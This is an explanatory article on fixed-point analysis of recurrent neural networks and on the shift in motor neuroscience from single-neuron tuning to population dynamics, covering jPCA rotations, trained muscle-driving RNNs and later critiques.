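# Computation through population dynamics and fixed-point analysis of recurrent networks

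## What does it mean to treat a neural network as a dynamical system?

Computation through population dynamics is an approach that tries to explain what networks of neurons do, in brains or in computers, by studying how the joint activity of all the units changes from moment to moment. Fixed-point analysis brings this approach to trained recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which apply the same weights at every time step and feed their own activity back to themselves. The analyst finds the states where the activity would stay constant if nothing disturbed it, then works out how the activity changes near those states. The approach and the analysis both rest on a modest amount of mathematics that applies to anything that changes in time.

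### States and the rule that moves them

*Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines a dynamical system as a set of variables together with the rules that determine how they evolve. The values of all the variables at one moment make up the state. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) introduces the idea with a frictionless pendulum, which has two variables, position and velocity. Position alone is not enough to describe the state, because a pendulum at the bottom of its swing may be moving left or right. The state space has one axis for each variable, so the pendulum's state space is a plane. The state is a point in that plane, and the path of the point over time is a trajectory. For the swinging pendulum, the trajectory is a closed loop. The flow field is the set of arrows, one at every point of the plane,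 that show where the state would go next. A push with a finger is an input. It moves the state off its path, and afterwards the state follows the arrows from its new point.

For a network of N units the state is a list of N numbers, x, and the rule is

dx/dt = F(x, u)

where u is the input and F turns the present state and input into a rate of change. F is what neuroscientists mean by the population dynamics. When the units are real neurons, the entries of x are usually firing rates, which experimenters estimate by counting spikes in windows of, say, 10 milliseconds. This leaves out a great deal, including ion channels, neurotransmitter levels and every cell the electrodes miss. Khona and Fiete accept the simplification where the rates suffice to predict how the circuit evolves on the time scale of interest. In an artificial network the difficulty disappears, since the researcher can read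 every unit and knows F exactly.

The standard form of F for such networks is the rate RNN, which Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, use with various inputs and outputs:

dx/dt = -x + J tanh(x) + B u

The first term makes each unit's activity decay towards zero. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range from -1 to 1. It acts on each unit separately, and its output represents a firing rate. The matrix J holds the recurrent weights, where J_ij is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i, and B holds the weights on the inputs. Time is measured in multiples of a single unit's decay time. The output is a weighted sum of the units' activity. Training adjusts the weights until the output matches a target, without specifying how the network should produce it.

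Many RNNs run in discrete steps instead. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, write the general rule as h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)), with h for the state and x for the input. The rate RNN takes this form if one advances it in steps of length a:

x(t+1) = (1 - a) x(t) + a [J tanh(x(t)) + B u(t)]

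A state that stays still under one version stays still under the other.

### One unit that stores one bit

The smallest case already shows how a network can remember. Take a single unit that excites itself with strength w and receives no input:

dx/dt = -x + w tanh(x)

A fixed point is a state that the dynamics leave unchanged while the input stays constant, so here it is any solution of x = w tanh(x). A small disturbance from a fixed point shrinks if the slope of the right-hand side there, -1 + w(1 - tanh²(x)), is negative, and grows if the slope is positive.

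With w = 0.5, the feedback is weaker than the decay everywhere, and the only fixed point is 0. The slope there is -0.5, so a small displacement shrinks as e^(-0.5t) and halves about every 1.4 time units. Without feedback it would halve about every 0.7 time units, so the feedback makes the memory last twice as long but does not stop it from fading.

With w = 2, there are three fixed points, at 0 and about ±1.915. At 0 the slope is +1, so small displacements grow. At the outer two points, tanh is nearly flat, so extra activity adds little feedback and the slope is about -0.83. The state therefore climbs from x = 1 to 1.915 and falls from x = 3 to the same value. Any positive starting state leads to the upper point, and any negative one leads to the lower point. The unit thus stores one bit, the sign of its starting state, with the unstable point at 0 as the boundary between the two outcomes.

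To change the bit, an input has to carry the state across that boundary. Suppose the unit rests at +1.915 and a constant input of -1 arrives. While the input is on, the upper fixed point no longer exists, and the only one left is near -2.99. The state moves towards it and passes zero after about three time units. If the input stops after that, the unit settles at -1.915 and the bit has flipped, but if it stops earlier, the state returns to +1.915. An input weaker than about -0.53 never flips the bit, however long it lasts, because the upper fixed point shifts but still exists. Each constant input therefore defines a separate system with its own fixed points. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* treats the successive periods of a task this way.

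The change from one stable state to two, called a pitchfork bifurcation, happens at w = 1, where feedback and decay balance at the origin. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) proves that a closely related discrete-time unit has one stable state for feedback strengths up to 1 and two above it, provided the input stays within a limited range around zero. The same bifurcation also occurs in larger networks as they learn. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) follows a network that stores patterns as stable states. Early in training, the zero state loses its stability and two new stable states appear, and more arise later through other bifurcations.

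### Many units

With more than one unit, the slope becomes a matrix called the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j gives the effect of a small change in unit j on the rate of change of unit i. For the rate RNN, that entry is J_ij (1 - tanh²(x_j)), with 1 subtracted on the diagonal for the decay. The factor 1 - tanh²(x_j) is close to 1 when x_j is near zero and close to 0 when unit j is saturated, so the same connection can have a strong effect in one part of state space and almost none in another.

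Near a fixed point, a small displacement d approximately obeys the linear equation dd/dt = A d, where A is the Jacobian at that point. The matrix A generally mixes the units, but it only stretches or shrinks displacements along certain directions, called eigenvectors. If A r = λ r, a displacement along the eigenvector r changes as e^(λt), where λ is the eigenvalue. The activity of N interacting units near the fixed point can therefore be described as N separate patterns, called modes, each of which grows or decays at its own rate.

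In a network of two units that excite each other with strength 2 and have no connections to themselves, the Jacobian at the origin has -1 on the diagonal and 2 off it. Its eigenvalues are +1, along the direction in which both units rise together, and -3, along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. Differences between the units therefore die out quickly, while their shared activity grows until the pair reaches one of two other fixed points. Both units equal +1.915 at one and -1.915 at the other, and the eigenvalues at each are about -0.83 and -1.17. This is the earlier one-bit memory spread over two units, and the sign of x₁ + x₂ determines where the state ends up. *Estimates on the domain of validity for Lyapunov-Schmidt reduction* (2024) places the transition at a connection strength of 1, as in the single unit, for a nearly identical pair in which tanh acts after the summation.

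The outer two points are attractors because every eigenvalue has a negative real part, so nearby states approach them from all directions. *Dynamical systems, attractors, and neural circuits* (Miller, 2016) compares an attractor to the bottom of a bowl with a ball in it. The origin is a saddle, which states approach along some directions and leave along others, as a ball might roll down from a ridge to a mountain pass and then into one of the valleys on either side. If states move away in every direction, the point is a repeller. Sussillo and Barak emphasize saddles with a single unstable direction in large networks. Such a saddle can draw in states from a large volume of state space and send them to one of two attractors, which makes it well suited to implementing a decision or a switch.

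Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, in which case the state rotates as it decays or grows, and the imaginary part sets the speed of rotation. In discrete time, by contrast, a mode decays if its eigenvalue has magnitude below 1. Maheswaranathan and colleagues convert this magnitude into a memory span of 1/|ln|λ|| steps. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives a span of 1.4 steps and one of 0.99 gives about 100, so small differences near 1 change the span greatly.

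The linear approximation holds only close to the fixed point. Vyas and colleagues show this with the Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system with three fixed points. Linear approximations describe the motion well near each fixed point but fail on trajectories that move farther away.

A network needs a continuous range of resting states to hold a continuous quantity, such as a running total of evidence. The simplest such range is a line attractor. If we replace tanh with the identity function in the one-unit example and set w = 1, feedback exactly cancels decay. The equation reduces to dx/dt = u, so the unit adds up its input and holds the total. A larger network can do the same along one direction, with an eigenvalue of zero, while activity in all other directions decays back to the line. The weight must be tuned precisely, however. With w = 0.99 the total leaks away with a time constant of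 100 time units, and with w = 1.01 it grows without limit. Khona and Fiete make this point about linear networks in general. Exact tuning may matter less in practice, because tasks have a limited duration and slow points, where the state hardly drifts during the task, can replace true fixed points. Miller notes that a row of closely spaced attractors can also approximate a line and resists noise better.

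A network may also never come to rest. A limit cycle is a closed loop that nearby trajectories approach, so the oscillation recovers from disturbance. A frictionless pendulum has no limit cycle, because a push permanently widens or narrows its swing. A single unit of the kind above cannot oscillate under constant input, because its state would have to move both ways through the same points on a line, and each point allows only one direction of motion. Large networks with strong asymmetric connections can become chaotic, so that tiny differences in the starting state grow until prediction fails. Mathematicians also call limit cycles attractors, but "attractor" on its own usually means a stable fixed point.

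### What enters a mode and where it ends up

A mode's right eigenvector, which is an eigenvector in the usual sense, gives the direction in which the mode's activity lies. How much of an input enters the mode depends instead on its left eigenvector ℓ, which satisfies ℓᵀA = λℓᵀ. The dot product of ℓ with the input measures this amount.

A two-unit linear network illustrates the difference between left and right eigenvectors. Unit 2 excites itself just enough to cancel its own decay, so it holds whatever value it receives. Unit 1 has no self-excitation and takes its input from unit 2. The network has a line attractor along (1, 1) because unit 1 always ends up copying unit 2. If the network starts at the origin and unit 1 receives a brief kick of size 1, the activity decays and the network returns to the origin. If unit 2 receives the same kick instead, the network settles at (1, 1) and both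 units stay active. Only the kick to unit 2 has a lasting effect, even though both kicks lie at the same angle to the line attractor. The left eigenvector is (0, 1) because the network retains only input to unit 2, while the right eigenvector is (1, 1) because both units hold the resulting memory.

If the connections are symmetric, as in the mutually exciting pair, left and right eigenvectors point the same way, but trained networks rarely have symmetric connections. For a discrete-time network near a fixed point, Maheswaranathan and colleagues write what remains of an input after k steps as a sum over modes of λᵏ r (ℓ · input), where "input" means the immediate change it causes in the state. The left eigenvector ℓ determines how much of the input enters each mode, the eigenvalue λ determines how long it lasts, and the right eigenvector r determines the direction it lies along in state space.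 For a line attractor, the left eigenvector is called the selection vector, and it matters for how networks ignore inputs.

### Drawing a thousand dimensions

A space with a thousand axes can't be plotted directly, so researchers usually reduce it to a few dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* describes as the most popular method for modelling continuous trajectories. They collect the states at many moments, subtract the average state, and compute how strongly each pair of units varies together. The eigenvectors of the resulting covariance matrix are the principal components. The first is the direction along which the states spread out most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. Figures typically plot trajectories along the first two or three components.

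This works because population activity tends to vary along few of its possible dimensions. *Multiregion neuronal activity* reports that across many brain areas and tasks, most of the variance in the firing of hundreds of neurons lies in far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. According to Vyas and colleagues, ten to twenty dimensions can often describe the activity of a hundred neurons, losing around 5% of the variance. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that two or three components captured about 90% of the variance in a network trained to classify reviews as positive or not. Before training, the activity of such a network spread over many more dimensions.

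Low-dimensional plots of network activity can mislead. PCA ranks directions by variance, but a direction with little variance may still be essential to the computation. When Sussillo and Barak plotted a 1,000-unit memory network on its first three principal components, the input pulses that switched its memories lay in other dimensions and needed a separate plot. Trajectories that are far apart in the full space can also appear to cross in a projection. Under constant input and without noise, they cannot actually cross, because the same state always has the same future. Vyas and colleagues therefore recommend using low-dimensional plots for intuition and keeping enough dimensions to capture nearly all the variance for any measurement.

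### Features, circuits and flow

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute, mostly describe them in terms of features and circuits rather than dynamics. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) treats features as the basic units of a network and defines each as a direction in a layer's activity space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. Its examples from an image classifier include detectors for curves at particular angles. Single neurons often don't correspond to single features, and one neuron in the same classifier responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature more loosely, as any geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation, made up of features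 or components, such as a language model's attention heads, and the connections through which they jointly produce some behaviour.

A dynamical explanation locates the mechanism in how the network's state changes over time. It explains the mutually exciting pair by two attractors, a saddle between them, and the direction along which the saddle pushes states apart. Neither unit stores the bit on its own, since without the connections the activity of each halves every 0.7 time units. The wiring diagram doesn't determine the behavior either. Miller builds several two-unit circuits with the same pattern of excitation and inhibition, and depending on connection strengths and excitability, one settles into a single steady state while another can oscillate. *Data-driven reduced modeling of neural dynamics* treats neurons as the degrees of freedom of a system whose evolution is the computation, even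 where the responses of single neurons can't be interpreted. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list trajectories through state space alongside neurons, features and circuits as things a mechanism might consist of. They regard these as compatible, though that is open to dispute.

Some units may have a clear meaning of their own, but the dynamical explanation does not depend on it. The explanation also makes predictions about the whole population. If a memory is an attractor, a push in almost any direction should fade, whichever units it hits, and only a push that carries the state past the saddle should change the stored memory.

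## Why did motor neuroscience turn from single neurons to population dynamics?

From the 1960s on, physiologists who studied movement mostly tried to work out the role of each neuron in motor cortex, a strip of the brain's surface that helps control the muscles through the spinal cord. They trained a monkey to repeat a few movements many times, recorded one cell at a time through a fine electrode, and looked for a property of the movement that the cell's firing rate followed, a dependence called the cell's tuning. This work produced robust results, but also puzzles that eventually led some researchers to population dynamics.

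### Force, direction and the population vector

Evarts began this line of work in the late 1960s by recording from motor cortex cells in monkeys that made push-pull movements. Many cells fired more for one direction than for the other, and their firing also varied with muscle force. By the time of Fetz and Cheney (1987), physiologists commonly regarded this link with force as typical of motor cortex cells.

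Two opposite directions reveal little about the directions in between. Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues (1982), in *On the relations between the direction of two-dimensional arm movements and cell discharge*, therefore had four monkeys move a handle from the center of a board to one of eight lights around it, spaced 45 degrees apart. Of the 323 cells they studied in detail, 241 changed their firing in an orderly way with direction, and in about three quarters of those the firing rate D followed a cosine:

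D = b₀ + c₁ cos(θ - θ₀)

Here θ is the direction of the movement and θ₀ is the cell's preferred direction, the one for which it fires most. A cell with b₀ = 20 and c₁ = 15 spikes per second fires at 35 spikes per second for movements in its preferred direction, 20 for movements at right angles to it, and 5 for movements in the opposite direction.

One such cell can't specify a direction, because every firing rate between its minimum and maximum fits two directions equally well. Cells that responded to only one of the eight directions were rare, so Georgopoulos and colleagues suggested that many cells with overlapping tuning together produce each movement. In *Neuronal population coding of movement direction*, Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986) showed how to read a direction from the cells together. They gave each cell an arrow along its preferred direction, set the arrow's length by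 how much the cell's activity changed, and added up the arrows. The sum, called the population vector, pointed in the direction the monkey moved its arm.

This works because the tuning is a cosine. Suppose four cells prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the arm moves towards 30 degrees. Their rates change by 0.87, 0.5, -0.87 and -0.5 times c₁. The first and third cells contribute 1.73c₁ along the horizontal axis, and the other two contribute c₁ along the vertical axis. An arrow with those components points at 30 degrees.

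The population vector already describes a population rather than a single neuron. It resembles a feature in the sense interpretability researchers use, because it links a property of the movement to weighted combinations of neurons. But it is a way of reading out activity, and it doesn't explain how the activity at one moment produces the activity at the next.

### What tuning could not settle

Researchers kept finding more things that cells seemed to be tuned to. In 1978 Thach found roughly equal proportions of cells related to muscle activity, to hand position and to the direction of the intended movement. *Movement Parameters and Neural Activity in Motor Cortex and Area 5* (1994) reports a regression of each cell's activity on the target's direction and the hand's position, velocity and acceleration. Even with the best time lag for each cell, the median fit explained 58% of the variance.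 Some of the rest was presumably noise, but much of it could have come from something else.

A better fit wouldn't have settled the question either, because the parameters of a movement are correlated. When a monkey reaches to the right, its hand moves right and the muscles that pull to the right work harder. The force a reach needs along a given axis varies roughly with the cosine of the angle between the reach and that axis, so a cell that only drove one muscle could appear to encode direction. Todorov developed this argument in detail in 2000. He assumed that motor cortex activates muscle groups directly, accounted for how muscles and joints behave, and showed that the population's output must then correlate with the hand's motion. The evidence that had seemed to favor a code for hand movement was therefore equally compatible with direct muscle control.

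In 1992, Eberhard Fetz had questioned a broader assumption, that networks of neurons work by explicitly coding variables that physiologists find meaningful. His article drew replies from many of the field's leading experimenters, several of whom took him to be dismissing single-neuron recording. He responded in *Saving the baby* (Fetz, 1992) that such recording was essential and that his doubt was about the coding assumption. He accepted that some cells follow a parameter well. Certain cells shown to influence a muscle even tracked steady force more faithfully than the motor units that produced it. But he observed that the more situations experimenters tested, the fewer cells stayed consistently related to any one parameter.

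Fetz proposed simulating networks that perform the task. He argued that experimenters can only guess what a cell's firing pattern is for in an animal, but can work it out in a simulated network by tracing the connections. Cells whose activity seems wrong for the task might make sense in such a network, because their inappropriate contributions could cancel one another. Two of his critics, Kalaska and Crammond, pointed out that researchers can pick out model units that happen to look like neurons just as easily as neurons that happen to follow a parameter. Fetz agreed that this was a risk and said the comparison should use representative sets of both model units and neurons.

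The findings that were hardest to explain concerned timing. In a delayed-reach task, the monkey sees the target but has to wait for a go cue, and many motor cortex neurons are already active during the wait. According to *A Dynamical Basis Set for Generating Reaches* (Churchland and Cunningham, 2014), researchers often assumed that a neuron that prefers rightward reaches would fire somewhat more while the monkey prepared one and even more during the reach. They also assumed that the movement would start when this preparatory activity crossed a threshold.

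Few neurons behaved like this. Churchland and Shenoy (2007), in *Temporal Complexity and Heterogeneity of Single-Neuron Activity in Premotor and Motor Cortex*, found widely varied responses. A neuron's rate might rise, fall and rise again within a single reach, and the reach that produced its highest rate often changed during the trial. A neuron's tuning during preparation also barely predicted its tuning during movement, with an average correlation of nearly zero. If preparatory activity were a weaker version of movement activity, that correlation should have been strongly positive.

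### Two equations

Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, began by setting two equations against each other. The first expresses the tuning view:

r_n(t) = f_n(param₁(t), param₂(t), param₃(t), ...)

The firing rate of neuron n at time t depends on parameters such as the hand's velocity or the target's position, and each neuron has its own tuning function f_n. The second equation expresses the dynamical view:

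dr/dt = f(r) + u

This is the general rule for a dynamical system, where the state r is the firing rates of all the neurons and the input u is a separate term. The rule contains no movement parameter. A neuron's firing rate may still correlate with velocity because the population's activity helps produce the movement, but on this view the correlation is a by-product.

On its own, the second equation can fit any recording, because a suitable u can produce any change in r. The proposal is testable because it requires the same f to apply to every reach, a restriction that Churchland and Cunningham call critical. Reaches that share one flow field can differ only because they start from different states.

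This gives preparatory activity a new role, which would be to bring the population to a suitable initial state from which the activity during movement unfolds. Similarly, the point from which a pendulum is released determines its swing without being a small version of it. The group had already proposed this in 2010, writing that preparatory activity "may instead play a more mechanistic role" than representing specific factors (quoted in Columbia University's *Mind In Motion*).

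The researchers guessed that the dynamics would be rotational, because many animals move by means of rhythmic neural activity and oscillations are good building blocks for muscle commands. To check that oscillations could build these commands, Churchland and colleagues simulated a system with two brief rotations, one fast and one slow, and fitted their sum to the electrical activity of a monkey's shoulder muscle. In one data set, the frequencies were 2.8 and 0.3 cycles per second for all 27 kinds of reach, and only the size and starting phase of each rotation and a constant offset varied. The correlation between the fit and the real muscle activity was 0.97 to 0.99 across data sets. This shows that rotations are sufficient to build the commands, but not that the brain uses them. Churchland and Cunningham note that short pulses of activity, which the traditional model generates, could also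 serve as building blocks.

### How jPCA looks for rotation

Principal component analysis ignores dynamics, so the group devised a further step, jPCA, to find planes in which the state rotates.

For each neuron, the researchers averaged the firing rate over all trials of the same reach. They took 200 milliseconds of activity, sampled every 10 milliseconds, starting when preparatory activity gives way to movement activity. They scaled the firing rates so that the most active neurons would not dominate, and at each moment they subtracted the average across all reaches, leaving only the differences between reaches. They then used principal component analysis to reduce the population's activity to six dimensions, so the state x at each moment was a list of six numbers.

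Next they estimated dx/dt from the differences between successive states and looked for the matrix that best predicted it from x, across all times and all reaches at once:

dx/dt = M x, with Mᵀ = -M

The condition on the right makes M skew-symmetric. Whatever effect dimension 1 has on dimension 2, dimension 2 has the opposite effect on dimension 1, and no dimension affects itself. With only two dimensions, this leaves a single free number ω:

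dx₁/dt = -ω x₂

dx₂/dt = ω x₁

A state at (1, 0) moves straight up, towards positive x₂. Once it reaches (0, 1), it moves left. Its velocity is always at right angles to the line joining it to the origin, so it circles the origin at ω radians per second. The eigenvalues, iω and -iω, have no real part, so the rotation neither grows nor decays. A 6 × 6 skew-symmetric matrix has three such pairs, each with its own plane, and the planes are at right angles to one another. The first jPCA plane is the one with the largest imaginary eigenvalues, where the fitted rotation is fastest.

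For monkey B's fast reaches, the largest rotation speed was 12.2 radians per second. At that speed, the state turns 2.44 radians, or about 140 degrees, in 200 milliseconds, and a full turn would take roughly half a second.

At this speed, a simple rotation can make single neurons look baffling. Suppose one reach starts at (1, 0) and another at (-1, 0), and a neuron's firing rate rises and falls with x₁. During preparation, the neuron fires more for the first reach. After 200 milliseconds, x₁ is -0.76 for the first reach and 0.76 for the second, so the neuron's preference has reversed even though the state has only rotated steadily. If the starting states of many reaches are spread evenly around the plane, the correlation between a neuron's preparatory tuning and its tuning t seconds later is cos(ωt). This correlation passes through zero after a quarter turn, about 130 milliseconds here, and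 averages zero over a full turn.

A skew-symmetric matrix always has imaginary eigenvalues, so finding them is not evidence that the data rotate. Churchland and Cunningham themselves ask whether the method might be a self-fulfilling prophecy. The evidence has to come from how well the rotational fit predicts the data compared with an unrestricted matrix, and from applying the same procedure to data that should not rotate. Restricting the search to the top six components also helped, because it excluded faint patterns that a search through a hundred dimensions might find.

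### Rotations in reaching monkeys

Churchland and colleagues analyzed 469 single neurons from the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys. They also analyzed 364 recordings from electrode arrays in two of the monkeys, and some of these recordings combined the spikes of several neurons. Two monkeys made straight reaches, and the other two also reached around barriers. Each of the nine data sets included between 27 and 108 kinds of reach.

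The population state rotated in every data set, for about one to one and a half cycles. The first jPCA plane captured 28% of the variance on average, compared with 29% for the second and third principal components together. Most data sets had two or three planes with rotations at different frequencies, and these planes together captured 50 to 70% of the variance.

The neural state rotated in the same direction for every reach in a data set, including reaches to opposite targets and reaches that curved clockwise or anticlockwise. The preparatory state determined the phase of the rotation. This pattern would be expected if the state followed a single flow field from different starting points, but is hard to explain if the rotation merely copies the path of the hand.

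The researchers ran the same analysis on simulated neurons. In one simulation the neurons were tuned to the hand's velocity and speed, and in the other to its position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Each simulation matched the recordings in number of neurons, firing rates and noise. Neurons in the second simulation had responses with several phases, much like those of real neurons, but neither simulated population rotated consistently. The rotational matrix predicted the change of state nearly as well as the best unrestricted matrix for the real neurons, but did poorly for the simulated ones. These controls are evidence against the two tuning models simulated, but they don't test others.

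Recorded muscle activity did not rotate consistently either, even though rotations can generate it. A rotation needs two patterns a quarter of a cycle apart, but the muscles need to receive only one of them. Similarly, a pendulum cannot swing without velocity, but its position alone could drive a machine.

Perhaps the most telling result is that the rotations were slightly slower when monkeys reached faster. If neurons encode what the hand is doing, one would expect their activity to unfold faster when the hand moves faster, whereas the simulation with two fixed frequencies predicts that it will not. Two monkeys were cued by the color of the target to reach fast or slowly. The rotations ran at 12.2 radians per second for fast reaches and 13.5 for slow ones in monkey B, and at 8.8 and 9.8 in monkey A. The rotations were also larger for fast reaches, which would produce the stronger swings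 in muscle activity that a faster reach requires.

The team had the theory before it saw these plots. According to The Transmitter's *How to teach this paper*, they at first presented the model before the data, but reversed the order because people found it puzzling. Churchland recalled that the idea had appealed to him long before they could test its final prediction, because it explained so many odd facts about single neurons. This makes the finding more persuasive than a pattern that someone noticed first and explained later, but it does not settle where the dynamics come from. Churchland and colleagues allowed that the circuit might lie within motor cortex or might include the spinal cord and deeper brain structures, though feedback from the moving arm could not explain the first 150 milliseconds or so, before the hand had moved. Researchers later disputed whether the rotations reveal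 a generator of movement at all.

### Networks trained to drive muscles

A flow field fitted to recordings doesn't explain why the brain would have that flow field and not another. Sussillo, Churchland and colleagues (2015), in *A neural network that finds a naturalistic solution for the production of muscle activity*, addressed this question with the kind of simulation Fetz had recommended. They trained RNNs of 300 units to reproduce the muscle activity of two monkeys during 27 kinds of reach. Each network received six constant inputs that identified the reach, and a hold signal whose removal was the cue to move. Muscle activity was the only training target, so the networks were never rewarded for resembling neurons.

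The researchers trained two versions. For one of them, training also penalized large weights, high firing rates and complicated trajectories, a practice called regularization. The other started with very rich dynamics and had no penalties. Both reproduced the muscle activity equally well, with an error of 7% for one monkey and 3% for the other, but they did it in different ways. The comparison for monkey J was as follows:

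| | Recorded neurons | Regularized network | Unregularized network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit of purely rotational dynamics (R²) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Frequencies, in cycles per second | 2.1, 1.3, 0.9 | 2.4, 1.6, 0.9 | 1.3, 0.8, 0.6 |
| Variance in the three planes | 45% | 50% | 41% |

Sussillo and colleagues also used canonical correlation analysis to compare activity patterns. This method finds the weighted sums of units in two populations that correlate most strongly. The ten strongest correlations between the regularized network and the neurons averaged 0.74. The averages for the unregularized network, an untrained network and two simulated populations of tuned neurons were between 0.49 and 0.59. Because the comparison uses the whole population, it partly addresses Kalaska and Crammond's concern about hand-picking model units that resemble neurons.

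The network's dynamics could be analyzed directly, unlike the brain's. In the regularized version, removing the hold signal left a single fixed point, and the states for all 27 reaches rotated around it. Linearizing the dynamics around this point gave a handful of longer-lasting modes, several of which oscillated at about 0.5 to 2.5 cycles per second and decayed over 100 to 400 milliseconds. The other modes decayed quickly. The unregularized version had a very large number of approximate fixed points, and its dynamics had no comparably simple explanation. The arm stayed still during preparation because the preparatory activity lay in directions that the output weights did not transmit.

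The exercise also tested jPCA. The researchers applied it to the regularized network's activity, and the frequencies and planes it found closely matched those they calculated from the connections. At least in this case, jPCA could recover the main dynamics from activity alone.

Some units in the network had responses that resembled the hand's position, velocity or speed. A physiologist recording from them could have reported tuning for each of these, although the network represented none of them and the patterns served only to generate its output. Because the network's mechanism is known, this is the study's strongest argument against inferring a neuron's function from its tuning.

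It is less clear how much the match reveals about the brain. The inputs that identified each reach came from the monkeys' recorded preparatory activity, so some similarity before the movement was built in. The researchers also imposed the preference for simple dynamics. In a separate set of training runs, the network's resemblance to the neurons kept increasing after the error in muscle activity had stopped falling, as the penalties pushed the network towards simpler solutions. Sussillo and colleagues conclude that motor cortex may have found a simple solution too, and note that the simpler network withstood noise in its inputs and damage to its connections much better. This robustness is a plausible reason for a brain to prefer a simple solution, but the task alone did not require one. In *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities*,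 Bu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) raise the further concern that such networks usually start from random weights and learn a single task, whereas a real motor cortex has already learned to control a body.

### Mixed selectivity beyond the motor system

Researchers who studied decisions, memory and planning had similar trouble interpreting single neurons. Many cells in the areas they recorded from responded to combinations of variables, a property known as mixed selectivity, which made the cells hard to label. Caltech's *The Neural Codes for Body Movements* gives the example of a neuron that responds when a person imagines moving either the left hand or the right shoulder.

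The variables can still be recovered from the activity of the population. Suppose that one neuron's rate changes by a + b and another's by a - b, where a and b are two variables the animal has to track. Neither a nor b can be determined from one neuron alone, but half the sum of the two changes is a and half their difference is b. The mixing can also be structured. In the Caltech recordings, individual neurons combined several variables, but the population encoded different body parts largely independently of one another.

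This argument is a reason to study populations instead of single neurons, but not yet a reason to study their dynamics. One could decode a and b from a single snapshot of the activity, much as Georgopoulos and colleagues decoded the direction of a reach. Dynamics are needed to explain how the activity gets from one state to another, for example how a stream of evidence turns into a choice. Mante and colleagues studied this in 2013 with recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to use one kind of evidence and ignore another.

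Single-neuron tuning and population dynamics can also be combined in one account. *Shared dynamics, diverse responses* (Musacchio, 2025) describes a study by Genkin and colleagues of decision-making in premotor cortex, where neurons respond in many different ways. Genkin and colleagues propose that a single decision variable evolves over each trial and that each neuron has its own tuning curve for that variable, just as a neuron in visual cortex has one for the orientation of a line. In this account neurons are still tuned, but to an internal quantity that changes according to the population's own dynamics and that an experimenter has to infer from the activity of many cells.

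## Does motor cortex generate movement by its own dynamics?

Churchland and colleagues left open where the rotations in motor cortex come from, but later papers often treated them as a sign of a pattern generator, a circuit that produces the commands for a movement largely on its own. That reading combines three claims: that the population state rotates, that a lawful flow produces the rotation, and that the flow arises within motor cortex. A flow is lawful if the present state largely determines how it will change next.

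Population activity can rotate even if the recorded units don't interact. If a timer switches on a row of lamps one after another, their joint state traces a curve, although no lamp affects any other. Even when activity follows a lawful flow, that flow can depend on more than motor cortex. Suppose motor cortex obeys dx/dt = f(x) + u, where the input u comes from an arm that moved because of earlier values of x. The state of cortex and arm together then determines what happens next, even if f contains no connections between cortical neurons.

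### Rotations from a fixed firing order

In *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics* (2019), Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues reanalyzed Churchland's recordings of 218 neurons during 108 kinds of reach to find out which firing patterns produce rotations. They averaged each neuron's response over all the reaches and sorted the neurons by when this average peaked. The sorted activity looked like a wave running through the population, and the order was roughly the same for individual reaches. They then split the neurons into early, middle and late groups and plotted each group's average activity on its own axis. The resulting paths curved in much the same way for all the reaches, even without jPCA, the method Churchland's group had devised to find rotations.

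Any two neurons that keep a fixed lag trace a curve of this kind. Lebedev and colleagues simulated 218 untuned neurons to show that nothing specific to motor cortex was needed. Each neuron produced a single bump of activity, slightly later than the neuron before it, and the height of the bump varied at random from reach to reach. At first jPCA found only noise. When they delayed the whole wave by 150 milliseconds in half of the reaches, clear circles appeared. Neurons that all peaked together never produced circles.

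Before it looks for rotations, jPCA subtracts each neuron's average response across reaches. Lebedev and colleagues consider this step arbitrary and blame it for the initial failure, since the simulated responses were so similar across reaches that the subtraction left little usable signal. When they skipped the subtraction, the wave produced circles without any change in its timing.

There is a case for the subtraction, though, because it removes rotations that come only from a firing order common to all reaches and keeps those in which the differences between reaches are coordinated across neurons. For example, two neurons might have rates a cos(ωt) and b sin(ωt), where a and b vary independently around 1 from reach to reach. Before the subtraction, the state turns anticlockwise in every reach. Afterwards only the deviations remain, with amplitudes a - 1 and b - 1, and the state turns clockwise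 whenever these have opposite signs, so the reaches no longer share a direction. If both neurons instead start later together in some reaches than in others, their deviations keep the quarter-cycle offset and the state turns the same way in every reach.

The real recordings did contain such coordination. With its default settings, jPCA showed rotations in the original data but not after Lebedev and colleagues shuffled the reaches separately for each neuron. So neurons peaking in a fixed order with random heights can't explain the original result, but a wave of activity that starts earlier in some reaches than in others still could.

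Lebedev and colleagues also used regression to turn the same recordings into a figure-eight, and the fit held for reaches they had left out. A figure-eight crosses itself, so no flow within the plane could produce it. This is a fair warning that a suitable projection can produce almost any curve. But their regression is less constrained than jPCA, which has to predict the state's rate of change from the state itself.

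Vyas and colleagues objected in their 2020 review that the timing and shape of real responses vary too much between reaches to resemble a simple sequence. Lebedev's group answered in *Rotational dynamics versus sequence-like responses* (2020) that many of the recorded neurons do keep their response shape and timing. They also found sequences among the more variable responses, and concluded that both kinds of response contribute to the rotations. They saw no contradiction in principle between sequences and population dynamics, which seems right, since recurrent connections can make neurons fire in order.

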